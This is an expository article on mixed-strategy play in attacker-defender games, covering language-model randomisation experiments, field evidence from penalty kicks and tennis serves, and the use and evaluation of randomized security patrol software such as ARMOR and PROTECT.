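| **Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
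| **Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

Because the column player's prizes are symmetrical, the column player is indifferent only when the row player chooses top half the time, whatever amount replaces the row player's $80 prize. The large prize should therefore change only the column player's behaviour, reducing the probability of left to 1/8. With that prize, Goeree and Holt's human subjects chose top 96% of the time.

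The models did the same. When they wrote out their reasoning before answering, they chose top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at the largest prize. In the column role, most of them chose left less often when the multiplier rose from 2 to 4, but their rate hardly changed when it rose to 8. GPT-6 Luna's rate of choosing left fell more gradually, to 23%, which is still almost twice the equilibrium rate.

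The similarity to people is limited. In a group that chooses top 96% of the time, some people choose the other option, but Gemma 4 gave the same answer all 40 times to most of the individual prompts. When the multiplier was 2, which made the game symmetrical, the models picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies. The models' average was close to one half, as in equilibrium play, only because Foster had listed each option first in half of the prompts.

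The models could often solve the game. Foster read a random sample of the replies, and every one from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single choice. One Gemma 4 reply described equilibrium play as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose top.

### What a random number generator repairs

Foster also tested whether the models could follow given odds, separately from whether they could choose the odds themselves. This task had no opponent, and the prompt stated the probabilities to use. With reasoning on, the models almost always picked the likelier option, so when told to choose an option three times in four, they chose it nearly every time.

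Showing a model its own earlier choices produced a different error. When Gemma 4 was told to choose an option with probability 1/3 in each of ten consecutive choices, it chose that option exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48. An opponent who noticed could predict the last choices in a sequence by counting the earlier ones.

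Foster then let the models call a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the odds a model should have used and how often it made each choice. Even perfect randomising would leave a gap of one to three points, because the number of replies is limited.

| Model | Stated odds, no tool | Stated odds, with tool | Game, with tool | How often it used the tool in the game at the higher multipliers |
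|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 85% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 38% (largest multiplier) |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 7% |

The tool almost eliminated errors in the task with stated odds. In the game, it helped only the models that used it, and several of those stopped using it as the prize grew, when top looked most attractive. Nemotron drew numbers in 94% of its decisions but still chose badly as the column player because it used the wrong odds.

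Even with the tool available, an opponent who knew a model's habits and played the best response could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. The gain against the other two, Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, was too small to distinguish from zero. Many users may delegate decisions to the same model, so an opponent could learn its habits from one user and exploit those habits against the others.

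Earlier studies found the same gap between knowing the odds and using them. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45%, and it answered "1" in 2 of 100 replies. Seven other models also switched abruptly between answers when the requested probability crossed 50%, and raising the setting that controls randomness in Gemini's output made almost no difference. In a matching game whose equilibrium is to choose heads 40% of the time, the models tended to work out the right odds but not follow them.

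When Yang and Zhang rewrote a similar game as a contest between a startup and a dominant firm, the models were less likely to look for a mixed strategy. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the dominant firm would expect it to go for the bigger prize, so it chose the smaller one. But the dominant firm could anticipate that choice too, and as with the fugitive choosing a bridge, there is no reason to stop at any particular step.

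Language models seem to sample poorly partly because of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared assistant models with the raw versions they came from. The assistants were worse at sampling in every model family, and each further stage of training widened the gap. However, a model that could not sample from a distribution could still describe it accurately in a single reply. This suggests that a defender could have the model propose the probabilities and use ordinary software to make the random draw.

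Foster found that no model randomised reliably without a tool, but a suitable prompt can partly make up for the lack of one. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a random-looking string and then derives its choice from it. In 100-game matches against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, a model using this method kept its average score near zero, which is the score that equal odds guarantee. The programs could see the full history of play, but the model could not. The string was therefore random enough to keep opponents built to find patterns from gaining an advantage. However, the test covers only equal odds, which are the easiest to produce.

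Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether models choose to randomise by offering five of them a ready-made random move in every round of a horse-racing game. The weaker models kept to their own plans whatever the prompt. The stronger ones used the random moves more often when told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, they often ignored the random moves and exploited the opponents' patterns, which is good play if the opponent is predictable. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments, so the details are uncertain.

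Language models may be better than people at exploiting patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared language models' play in rock-paper-scissors with records of 411 people making 129,087 choices against simple programs. The most advanced models modeled the opponent in a more sophisticated way than people did. All of the researchers worked for Google, which makes some of the models.

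This is consistent with the failures of mixing, because predicting an opponent and being unpredictable are different skills, and the models tested so far are better at predicting. The six models in Foster's study do not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those stronger models.

### Small stakes, short sessions and students

The main advantage of laboratory experiments is that the payoffs are known. Holt and Palfrey could raise both gains at site 1 by exactly 4 without changing anything else. Researchers can't do this with pipeline attacks or penalty kicks, and without such control it would be much harder to establish that attack rates rise, contrary to the Nash equilibrium prediction.

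The stakes were small, however. Holt and Palfrey's students earned about $30 for 45 minutes, but a single choice was worth cents, and straying slightly from the equilibrium odds cost them almost nothing. Moisan and Gonzalez paid an average of $0.88 for about five minutes. Small departures from equilibrium in these experiments may therefore only reflect weak incentives. Large ones, such as a rate of 0.59 where the equilibrium rate is 0.33, are harder to explain this way. Foster did not pay the models, and raising the imaginary base prize from $10 to $1,000 did not consistently move their choices towards equilibrium.

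Subjects may also lack experience, since twenty rounds is a short time to learn a game. However, Holt and Palfrey saw no clear trend over the rounds, and the students in *Man versus Nash* were still not playing the equilibrium odds after 100 rounds or more. The neutral labels stop people from acting on their feelings about terrorism, but they also exclude whatever a trained guard would know.

Several experiments used only students, but others recruited more widely. In *Behavioral validation for a game-theoretic model of attacker strategic decisions*, Kapadia, Unson and colleagues (2025) had 454 American adults decide whether to attack in 24 scenarios. The results were generally consistent with their game model. People attacked more when the target was undefended and the expected gain was high, and they preferred a likely small reward to an unlikely large one. The experiment had no live defender,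 so it tested how attackers weigh targets but did not test mixing.

*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* describes an online version of the contest over the defender's money, with participants from 51 countries who each made 27 decisions as attacker and 27 as defender. Each unit was worth one minute's pay at the average wage in the participant's country, and participants could invest at most ten units in a decision. They got no feedback between decisions, which kept the decisions independent but gave them no chance to learn, unlike professional goalkeepers, who have had years of feedback.

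## Penalty kicks and tennis serves as natural tests

A penalty kick in soccer is an attacker-defender game that professionals play for high stakes after years of practice. The kicker shoots from 12 yards at a goal eight yards wide and picks a side, and the goalkeeper picks a side to dive to. The keeper doesn't have time to see where the ball is going before choosing. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) puts the ball's flight at about 0.3 seconds, less than a keeper needs to react and move. *Stop Guessing* (Bransen, Janssen and Davis, 2025) gives 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, which still leaves very little time.

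A tennis receiver has the same problem. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) report in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* that about 0.45 seconds pass between the serve and the first bounce in men's professional tennis. So the receiver has to guess left or right and lean that way.

As in the two-site game, one side would always gain by switching, so neither game has a pure equilibrium.

### A scoring matrix for penalties

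Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. He sorted them by the kicker's *natural side*, the side where a kick with the inside of the stronger foot tends to go. For a right-footed kicker, this is the goalkeeper's right. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

| | Kick to natural side | Kick to other side |
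|---|---|---|
| **Dive to natural side** | 69.92 | 94.97 |
| **Dive to other side** | 92.91 | 58.30 |

Both scoring rates for a wrong dive are higher than both rates for a correct one, so there is no saddle point. Suppose the keeper dives to the natural side with probability g. A kick to the natural side then scores 92.91 − 22.99g percent of the time, and a kick to the other side scores 58.30 + 36.67g. These rates are equal, at 79.6%, when g is 0.580. The same calculation for the kicker gives a probability of 0.615 of kicking to the natural side.

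The keepers in the data dived to the natural side 57.7% of the time, and the kickers aimed there 60.0% of the time. This match is less impressive than it looks. The 58.0% is, by construction, the dive rate at which both kicks score equally often. If the two sides choose independently, the real dive rate will be close to it whenever kickers do about equally well on both sides. The matrix also treats hundreds of different players as one pair, and counts the 7.5% of kicks that went down the middle as natural-side kicks. (Players told Palacios-Huerta that they found the two equally natural.)

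### Two predictions, and what they test

Under the indifference condition, every choice that a player uses should succeed equally often. Successive choices should also be independent of each other.

The equal-success test is a test of the opponent's play, because a kicker's success rates on the two sides are equal only if keepers dive in the right proportions, whatever the kicker's own proportions are. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, illustrate this with an invented but realistic matrix of how often a tennis server wins the point.

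| | Serve left | Serve right |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver leans left** | 58 | 73 |
| **Receiver leans right** | 79 | 49 |

A receiver who leans left two-thirds of the time holds the server to 65% of points, whether the serve goes left or right. If the receiver leaned each way half the time, the server would win 68.5% of points when serving left and 61% when serving right.

The matrix had to be hypothetical because nobody can see which way a receiver is guessing. Match data include only where each serve went and who won the point. That is enough to test whether serves in each direction win equally often, but not to calculate how often a server should choose each direction.

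### Ten matches and 42 soccer players

Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten men's matches from major tournaments, mostly finals. They treated each match as four separate games, one for each combination of server and the side of the court he served from. Their data covered 40 games and 3,026 first serves.

Palacios-Huerta tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30 penalties. Both studies checked independence by counting runs, as the laboratory experiments did. The table gives the number of cases that failed each test at the 5% level, with the number expected by chance in brackets. The last row comes from Walker and Wooders' reanalysis of Barry O'Neill's 1987 card-game experiment.

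| Data | Cases | Failed equal success | Failed independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis servers | 40 | 1 (2) | 5 (2) |
| Penalty kickers and keepers | 42 | 3 (2.1) | 2 (2.1) |
| O'Neill's subjects | 50 | 10 (2.5) | 15 (2.5) |

The tennis players won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. But as a group, they switched sides too often for their serves to be independent. The soccer players passed both tests. They also passed the independence test in penalty shootouts, where players have less time between kicks to forget what happened last.

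*Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play* later found the same two results for penalties in German professional soccer, and an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021) reports that Diego Maradona's career penalties pass both tests.

Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) had 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues, too few per player for most individual tests, so they worked out which of the theory's predictions should still hold when data from many different players are pooled. One is that kickers should choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, and they did. The evidence was weaker among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks. Gauriot and colleagues note that five of them failed the equal-success test at the 10% level, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance.

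### Small samples rarely fail

A player's passing the test is weak evidence if almost any player would pass it. Catanha, who played for Celta in Spain, took 39 of the penalties in the sample. He scored 74% of the time on one side and 90% on the other, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If keepers split their dives evenly instead of 58:42, kickers would score 81.4% of the time on the natural side and 76.6% on the other, based on the matrix above. Reliably detecting that gap for one kicker would take more than 2,000 penalties.

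A joint test of all the kickers is more sensitive. Palacios-Huerta reports that his would detect an even split 70% of the time, but this is hard to reconcile with his own scoring rates. Even if one player had taken all 808 kicks in the test, a five-point gap would be statistically significant less than 40% of the time. The tennis test was somewhat more sensitive. Walker and Wooders calculated that it would detect receivers who leaned each way equally often 58% of the time. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* also found that men's, women's and junior matches passed its tests, but argued that the equal-success test may lack power.

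Because the gap is small, a keeper who split dives evenly would concede at most two more goals per hundred penalties than one who used the optimal odds, so neither side has much reason to get the odds exactly right.

### Half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues, including Wooders, who also worked on the Wimbledon study, addressed the complaint about small samples by analyzing 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches played between 2005 and 2009. Their data came from Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system that tournaments use to settle disputed line calls. They included every match with usable data, which also addresses the objection that the Wimbledon study used only ten matches, all of them long. A match may be long partly because both players are mixing well.

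Men's first serves fitted the equal-success prediction very closely. Tests at the 5% level rejected it in 5.06% of 7,198 cases, and a joint test of all the cases did not come close to rejecting it. Few tests in this literature were as likely to detect a departure from the prediction.

For women, the joint result was borderline. The test includes a random draw to correct for the small whole-number counts in each match, so the researchers ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal success in 45% of the runs. The departures came from matches where the receiver ranked below the median, and the data from the other matches fitted the theory well.

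Both men and women clearly switched direction too often for their serves to be independent. For players who serve right half the time overall, the fitted model gives men a 42% chance of serving right again after a serve to the right, and women a 34% chance. This habit was weaker among higher-ranked men, but rank made no difference among women.

Gauriot and colleagues suggest that mistakes do more harm in men's tennis because the serve is faster. Nearly 9% of men's first serves are aces, which the receiver can't touch, compared with about 4% of women's. A man who receives badly may not win enough matches to appear in the data.

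### Different opponents in one sample

Another advantage of tennis over soccer is that one server faces the same receiver dozens of times in an afternoon. A penalty taker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, and Gauriot and colleagues criticise Palacios-Huerta for ignoring this.

Suppose a kicker scores 90% of the time on either side against a weak keeper and 70% on either side against a strong one. The kicker aims at the natural side eight times in ten against the weak keeper and four times in ten against the strong one. Against each keeper, the two sides have equal success rates, as the theory requires. But pooling ten kicks against each keeper gives an expected success rate of 83% on the natural side and 75% on the other, which looks like evidence against the theory.

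Pooling data from different keepers can also hide real departures from equilibrium play. If half the keepers dive right too often and the other half dive left too often, a kicker who faces both kinds may score equally often on both sides.

The working paper *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* shows that treating different opponents as identical produces false rejections of the theory. Sentana (2025), in the related *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided this problem by having junior players take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents. The results were consistent with the theory, with a reservation about the least experienced goalkeepers.

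### Keepers who wait

The 2×2 model assumes that neither player reacts to the other, but some do. Bransen and colleagues studied 7,872 penalties annotated by experts. The kicker watched the keeper before choosing a side in 20.6% of them. Keepers delayed their dive to read the kicker's movements in 38.5% of the 3,997 kicks for which the dive's timing was known. A late dive is more likely to go the right way but covers less of the goal.

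They added these options to the matrix and solved it. In equilibrium, the keeper dives late 87% of the time and the kicker never decides in advance to shoot down the middle. Real kickers did that 11.5% of the time, although such kicks scored only 27% of the time against a late dive. Against the mix of kicks that players actually took, these scoring rates imply that a late dive concedes a goal about 72% of the time, compared with 80% for an early dive to the kicker's weaker side.

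On these numbers, keepers are making a large mistake. Bransen and colleagues think it more likely that not every keeper can dive late effectively. If the keepers who wait are mostly those who are good at it, the matrix overstates what the others would gain by copying them. The players may then be choosing sensibly in games with different payoffs, which a single average matrix can't represent.

### A case against equilibrium at the top

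In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) rejected the hypothesis that serves in different directions were equally successful for most of the elite servers they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They distinguished three directions (left, right and at the receiver's body), had about ten times as many serves per pair of players as the Wimbledon study, and analysed whole service games instead of separate points.

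A tennis player wins a game by taking at least four points and leading by two, so a small advantage on each point becomes a larger advantage over the game. A server who wins 55% of points wins about 62% of games.

Their model also offers an explanation for excess switching that is consistent with equilibrium play. A serve to the same place as the previous one may be easier to hit or easier to return. Either effect would make the payoffs depend on earlier serves, so equilibrium play would not be independent from one serve to the next.

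Anderson and colleagues estimate that the best serving plan would raise the share of service games Nadal wins against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. If he had the same chance of winning each point, that chance would rise from about 59% to 71%, an increase twice the gap between professional men and women on serve. They still found gains after allowing for errors in their estimates, but the figures assume that the receiver doesn't adapt. They don't recommend the plan to players because it uses no randomness and a receiver would eventually learn it. They also calculated mixed plans that are harder to detect, and these improved the servers' results too.

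*Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) also found departures from minimax play in data on baseball and American football.

### From the pitch to the laboratory

Even where professionals play as the theory predicts, the data don't show why. Years of practice may teach players to mix, or competition may remove those who can't. Professional teams have little reason to employ a goalkeeper whose dives every kicker can predict, so such keepers rarely appear in the samples.

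If practice teaches a general skill, professionals should also mix well in unfamiliar games. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional soccer players kept very close to the equilibrium odds in laboratory experiments with abstract games.

Levitt, List and Reiley, in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, ran the same kind of test on college students, bridge professionals, world-class poker players and American professional soccer players, and could not reproduce the result. John Wooders reanalysed the data from the original study and argued that its soccer players had not followed the equilibrium either.

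The failed replication is stronger evidence because it covered several kinds of expert, including poker players, who randomise for a living. It also fits Palacios-Huerta's own account of penalties, in which players act on instinct developed over years of playing soccer. That instinct may not help with a card game or a guard roster.

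## Randomised patrols and inspections in use

People who write guard rosters by hand tend to switch too often, as tennis servers do when choosing sides. The police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) used to move a single daily checkpoint around the roads into the airport. They varied the order a little, but Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) found in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that the checkpoint was never on the same road two days running. An attacker who saw the checkpoint on a road one day could take that road the next day and be sure of not meeting it.

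In August 2007 the police began scheduling vehicle checkpoints with ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California (USC) that computes a mixed strategy and draws the schedule from it. In November they extended it to the dog teams that search the terminals for bombs. By January 2009 officers at the checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles.

### From payoffs to a roster

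The calculation starts with a list of targets, which are the inbound roads for the checkpoints and the terminals for the dogs. The attacker picks one target or stays away. Each target needs four payoffs, two for each side, depending on whether the attack meets a guard. Jain and colleagues give this illustration:

| | Guard there | No guard there |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender's payoff** | 5 | −20 |
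| **Attacker's payoff** | −10 | 30 |

If the probability of a guard is c, the attacker's expected payoff is 30 − 40c, so the attacker does better to stay away when c is above 3/4. The police rarely have enough units to guard every target with that probability.

According to Pita, Jain and colleagues in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, police and other experts estimate payoffs that reflect the damage an attacker could do from a given road and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which falls when traffic is heavy. The game isn't zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain from the publicity. The police also specify several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. They might, for example, put a 20% chance on a well-financed group and 80% on an amateur.

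ARMOR solves the commitment model, in which attackers can observe the defender's probabilities but not the choice drawn from them. Pita and colleagues illustrate the result with two checkpoints and three roads, where roads A and B matter much more than road C.

| Roads with checkpoints | Probability |
|---|---|
| A and B | 70% |
| A and C | 15% |
| B and C | 15% |

Roads A and B each have a checkpoint 85% of the time and road C 30% of the time. For each time slot, the program solves a new game, because traffic and passenger numbers change during the day, and picks one of the three pairs of roads at random. The officers see a spreadsheet of times and places. The largest game, used to schedule the dogs, had 784 choices for the police and eight for each type of attacker.

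Pita and colleagues published how often each checkpoint was used during one daily shift over two weeks. The fourth checkpoint was never used in the first week but accounted for 14% of use in the second. An attacker who watched for only the first week would have concluded that the police never used it. Learning the odds by surveillance takes time, and Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that every attacker will watch for long enough, especially if the guards are undercover. Whether the attacker watches matters little at LAX, because any unit can go to any target. With one type of attacker, the same odds are then best in either case.

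### Flights, airports and harbours

That guarantee doesn't extend to the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover armed officers on passenger flights. A marshal can't take overlapping flights and must return home, so the service has to choose among whole tours. IRIS, the program the USC group built for the service, went into limited use in October 2009.

The payoffs were a bigger obstacle than the tours. In a test with one week's real schedule of 2,571 flights, four payoffs per flight would have required 10,284 entries. IRIS users instead enter values for attributes that flights share, and the system calculates each flight's payoffs from them. This took 114 entries, and the number doesn't grow with the number of flights. But a mistake about one attribute affects every flight that has it.

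At an airport with many kinds of security, an attacker can also choose a method that avoids whatever is on duty. If staff always screened passengers and never luggage, for example, the attacker would use a suitcase bomb. *GUARDS*, by Pita, Tambe and colleagues, describes a program that accounts for this, built for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects more than 400 US airports. The program defines an attack by the area it hits and the security activities it avoids, rather than by weapon, and each activity avoided lowers the attacker's payoff. If staff choose at random between two equivalent activities and the attacker has prepared to avoid one of them, the attack succeeds half the time. In the paper's example, the defender gets 4 for stopping the attack and −8 for failing, an average of −2.

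No research team could interview staff at 400 airports, so TSA headquarters defined the areas and activities, and each airport was to work out its own payoffs by answering questions such as how many people an attack might kill.

PROTECT, the Coast Guard's program, uses a different kind of pure strategy, a complete boat trip. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, first let boats go from any target in Boston harbour to almost any other. That required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and looked like micromanaging the crews. The researchers then grouped the targets into nine patrol areas and had the program list every round trip from the base that fits the time limit. At each stop the crew carries out a shorter or longer activity, and longer ones protect better but leave time for fewer stops.

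PROTECT, which the Coast Guard began using in April 2011, also assumes that attackers make quantal response errors. Nobody knows how precise a terrorist is. With Boston's payoffs, a λ of 0.5 is close to choosing targets at random and a λ of 4 is close to always choosing the best one. An and colleagues settled on 1.5, which gave the best average result over that range. (The figure isn't comparable with the 0.7 for Holt and Palfrey's students, because λ depends on the units of the payoffs.)

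In February 2016 the USC group announced PAWS, which adapts this work to protecting wildlife, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). Poaching should be a better testing ground than terrorism because poachers strike often and leave snares and carcasses, so rangers can compare where a model predicts attacks with where they happen. The announcement is not itself evidence that patrols planned this way catch more poachers.

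It is unclear whether any of these programs is still running in 2025 and 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard writes on an undated web page that its Boston station "continues using PROTECT", but the text comes from its *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). The developers' accounts of ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS show that agencies adopted or tried the programs, but these accounts date from 2008 to 2012, when GUARDS was still being evaluated at a single airport.

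### Tests against simulated and paid attackers

Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with patrols that treat every terminal alike. They used the real payoffs from LAX and assumed that the attacker knows the patrol probabilities and responds optimally.

| Schedule | Dog teams | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 6 | −1.47 |
| ARMOR | 3 | 1.11 |
| ARMOR | 5 | 3.38 |
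| ARMOR | 6 | 4.41 |

Three teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on the equal-odds schedule. But with the same number of teams, ARMOR's schedule was bound to do at least as well, because the program optimises for the same payoffs and kind of attacker that the test used. The size of the gap mainly reflects how unequal the police thought the terminals were. In a similar test for air marshals, with invented payoffs, equal odds did 19% worse than IRIS's method across the largest region.

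In a fairer simulation, the attacker did not know the odds in advance and had to look for patterns by watching one checkpoint move among five roads for up to 100 days. Over 100 trials at each length of surveillance, ARMOR's schedule gave the defender a better average result than either of two schedules representing the police's old habits, a strict rotation and a random schedule that never repeats a road on consecutive days. This supports the case against hand-made rosters, although a real attacker may be better or worse at spotting patterns than the simulated one.

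The developers also tested ARMOR on paid subjects, who played the attackers in a computer game about pirates guarding treasure. Subjects saw the payoffs and were given anything from no information to complete information about the defence. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that ARMOR's schedules beat equal odds in every condition, often by a wide margin. This is better evidence than the simulations because the attackers could play badly or unexpectedly. However, they were still volunteers in a game, and equal odds is a weak baseline when targets differ greatly in value.

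### Seizures and mock attackers

Police at LAX checkpoints found 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full calendar year. In January 2009 alone, they found firearms in seven stops, one of which involved a vehicle carrying 16 handguns and several rifles.

These numbers can't show that randomising helped. Taylor and colleagues mention that a larger security budget paid for several checkpoints a day instead of one, and more checkpoints will find more drugs wherever they are placed. The figures also aren't given per vehicle inspected. Drivers carrying drugs are not the attackers in the model, and Pita and colleagues concede that the arrests didn't come from a controlled experiment. It is also unclear whether more arrests would mean the checkpoints were working, since a checkpoint that deterred smugglers would find fewer of them.

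The Coast Guard could compare its patrols before and after PROTECT with resources unchanged. The old patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped off on another, and they didn't visit the most valuable areas consistently. Under PROTECT, the weekly dip disappeared and patrols visited the valuable areas consistently. This is solid evidence that the program changed the patrols as intended.

The evidence about attackers is weaker. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence in Boston had improved, but An and colleagues give no figures. The team's advice had also helped shape PROTECT's model of the attacker, so it was not a neutral judge. Crews began reporting illicit activity in the harbour, where there had been no documented reports before, but they had also received better guidance on how to patrol. Boston was also an easy case because of its simple, constrained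 geography, which Defense Media Network says was part of the reason planners chose it. Success there is therefore weaker evidence of how well PROTECT would work in New York.

The people who built the systems did most of these evaluations, and the PROTECT evaluation has Coast Guard officers among its authors. The Air Marshal Service ran its own evaluation of IRIS and disclosed only that the program met its requirements. Jain and colleagues regard continued use by the agencies as perhaps the most conclusive evidence. Continued use shows that the software is practical and that officers prefer it to making rosters by hand, but an agency can be satisfied with a schedule that doesn't prevent attacks.

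Better studies are scarce for good reasons. Tambe (2012), who led the USC group when it built these programs, notes that attackers won't cooperate with an evaluation and that data on real terrorist attacks are very limited. Measuring deterrence would require counting attacks that never happened. Switching a system on and off at one airport would be impractical and possibly unethical, and attackers watching over several months would respond to the mixture of old and new schedules.

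Because GUARDS was a national system, the TSA could have introduced it at randomly chosen airports and sent test attackers both to those airports and to the rest. Such tests are costly, and Taylor and colleagues warn that they can endanger staff who don't know the attack is a drill. But the airports without GUARDS would have served as a control group, which none of the published field evaluations has.

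Even a measured drop in attacks at one site might only mean that attackers went elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues count that as a success because the airport's police are responsible only for the airport, but a government would see it differently.

### Guessed payoffs

A program's results depend on its estimates of what attackers want, and wrong estimates can make it less effective than guarding every site with equal probability. Suppose the defender in the two-site game believes that an unguarded site 1 is worth 6 to the attacker when it is really worth 8. The defender will then guard site 2 with probability 5/7 instead of 5/9. The attacker goes to site 1 and gains 6.29 on average, compared with 5.33 if the defender had known the true payoffs. Guarding each site with probability 1/2 would have limited the attacker's average gain to 5.5.

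Taylor and colleagues tested ARMOR by multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This offers limited reassurance because, as in the two-site game, the best odds against one type of attacker depend on the attacker's payoffs, which the police have to guess. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. Pita and colleagues found that the odds hardly changed as the share of one attacker type rose from 10% to 90%, so the police don't need a precise estimate of how common each type is.

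### Attackers who don't optimise

PROTECT schedules patrols on the assumption that attackers make errors. In simulations with Boston's payoffs, its schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker over most of the plausible range of λ. When the simulated crews departed from their planned coverage, as real crews do when other duties interrupt a patrol, PROTECT's schedule did better at every λ tested.

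Errors needn't follow the quantal response formula, though. In *Attacker Deterrence and Perceived Risk in a Stackelberg Security Game*, Ridinger, John and colleagues (2016) had subjects attack targets under two defences with equal expected payoffs. The defender either guarded a single target at random or guarded all of them imperfectly. Subjects who faced only one kind of defence behaved similarly under either, but those who could choose preferred to face the fixed, imperfect guard. Randomising may therefore protect one site while diverting attackers to a neighbouring site that doesn't randomise.

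### Staff who change the draw

ARMOR lets officers force or forbid a checkpoint, because they may have intelligence that the program lacks. If they forbid road C in the three-road example, the program always picks A and B, and an attacker who notices this can use C without meeting a checkpoint. The program warns officers when they forbid a likely choice or force an unlikely one, but it doesn't stop them. According to Jain and colleagues, the officers at LAX chose not to modify the schedules.

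A subtler risk is redrawing until the result looks random enough. Suppose an officer redraws whenever the pair of roads matches yesterday's. The share of days with checkpoints on both A and B would fall from 70% to about 45%. The day after checkpoints on A and B, an attacker would know that road A had only a 50% chance of a checkpoint instead of 85%, so the officer's attempt to vary the schedule would recreate the weakness of the old rotation.

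When PROTECT kept sending boats to the same area, Coast Guard staff asked whether it was broken. That area turned out to be far more valuable than the ones the program rarely chose. Staff also noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. If a program picks one of 24 start hours at random each day, each hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up in 60 days, so one would expect about two hours to be missing. An and colleagues responded by writing a briefing on probability for lay readers.

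### Explaining the draw after an attack

Such explanations would be much harder after an attack. If a bomber drives in along a road that was not drawn for a checkpoint, the police will sound negligent when they say the computer chose another road. But when there are too few officers to cover every road, any schedule leaves some road open, and a fixed schedule lets the attacker find out which. The police can defend the odds if they have recorded them beforehand, along with the estimates used to calculate them. Defending the estimates may be more painful, because they assign a numerical value to the lives at each terminal.

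One successful attack is also weak evidence about whether the odds were right. In the three-road example, an attacker who picks road A finds it open 15% of the time by luck. Two attackers in a row would both find it open by chance only about one time in 44, so if that happens, the police should suspect that someone is leaking the draw.
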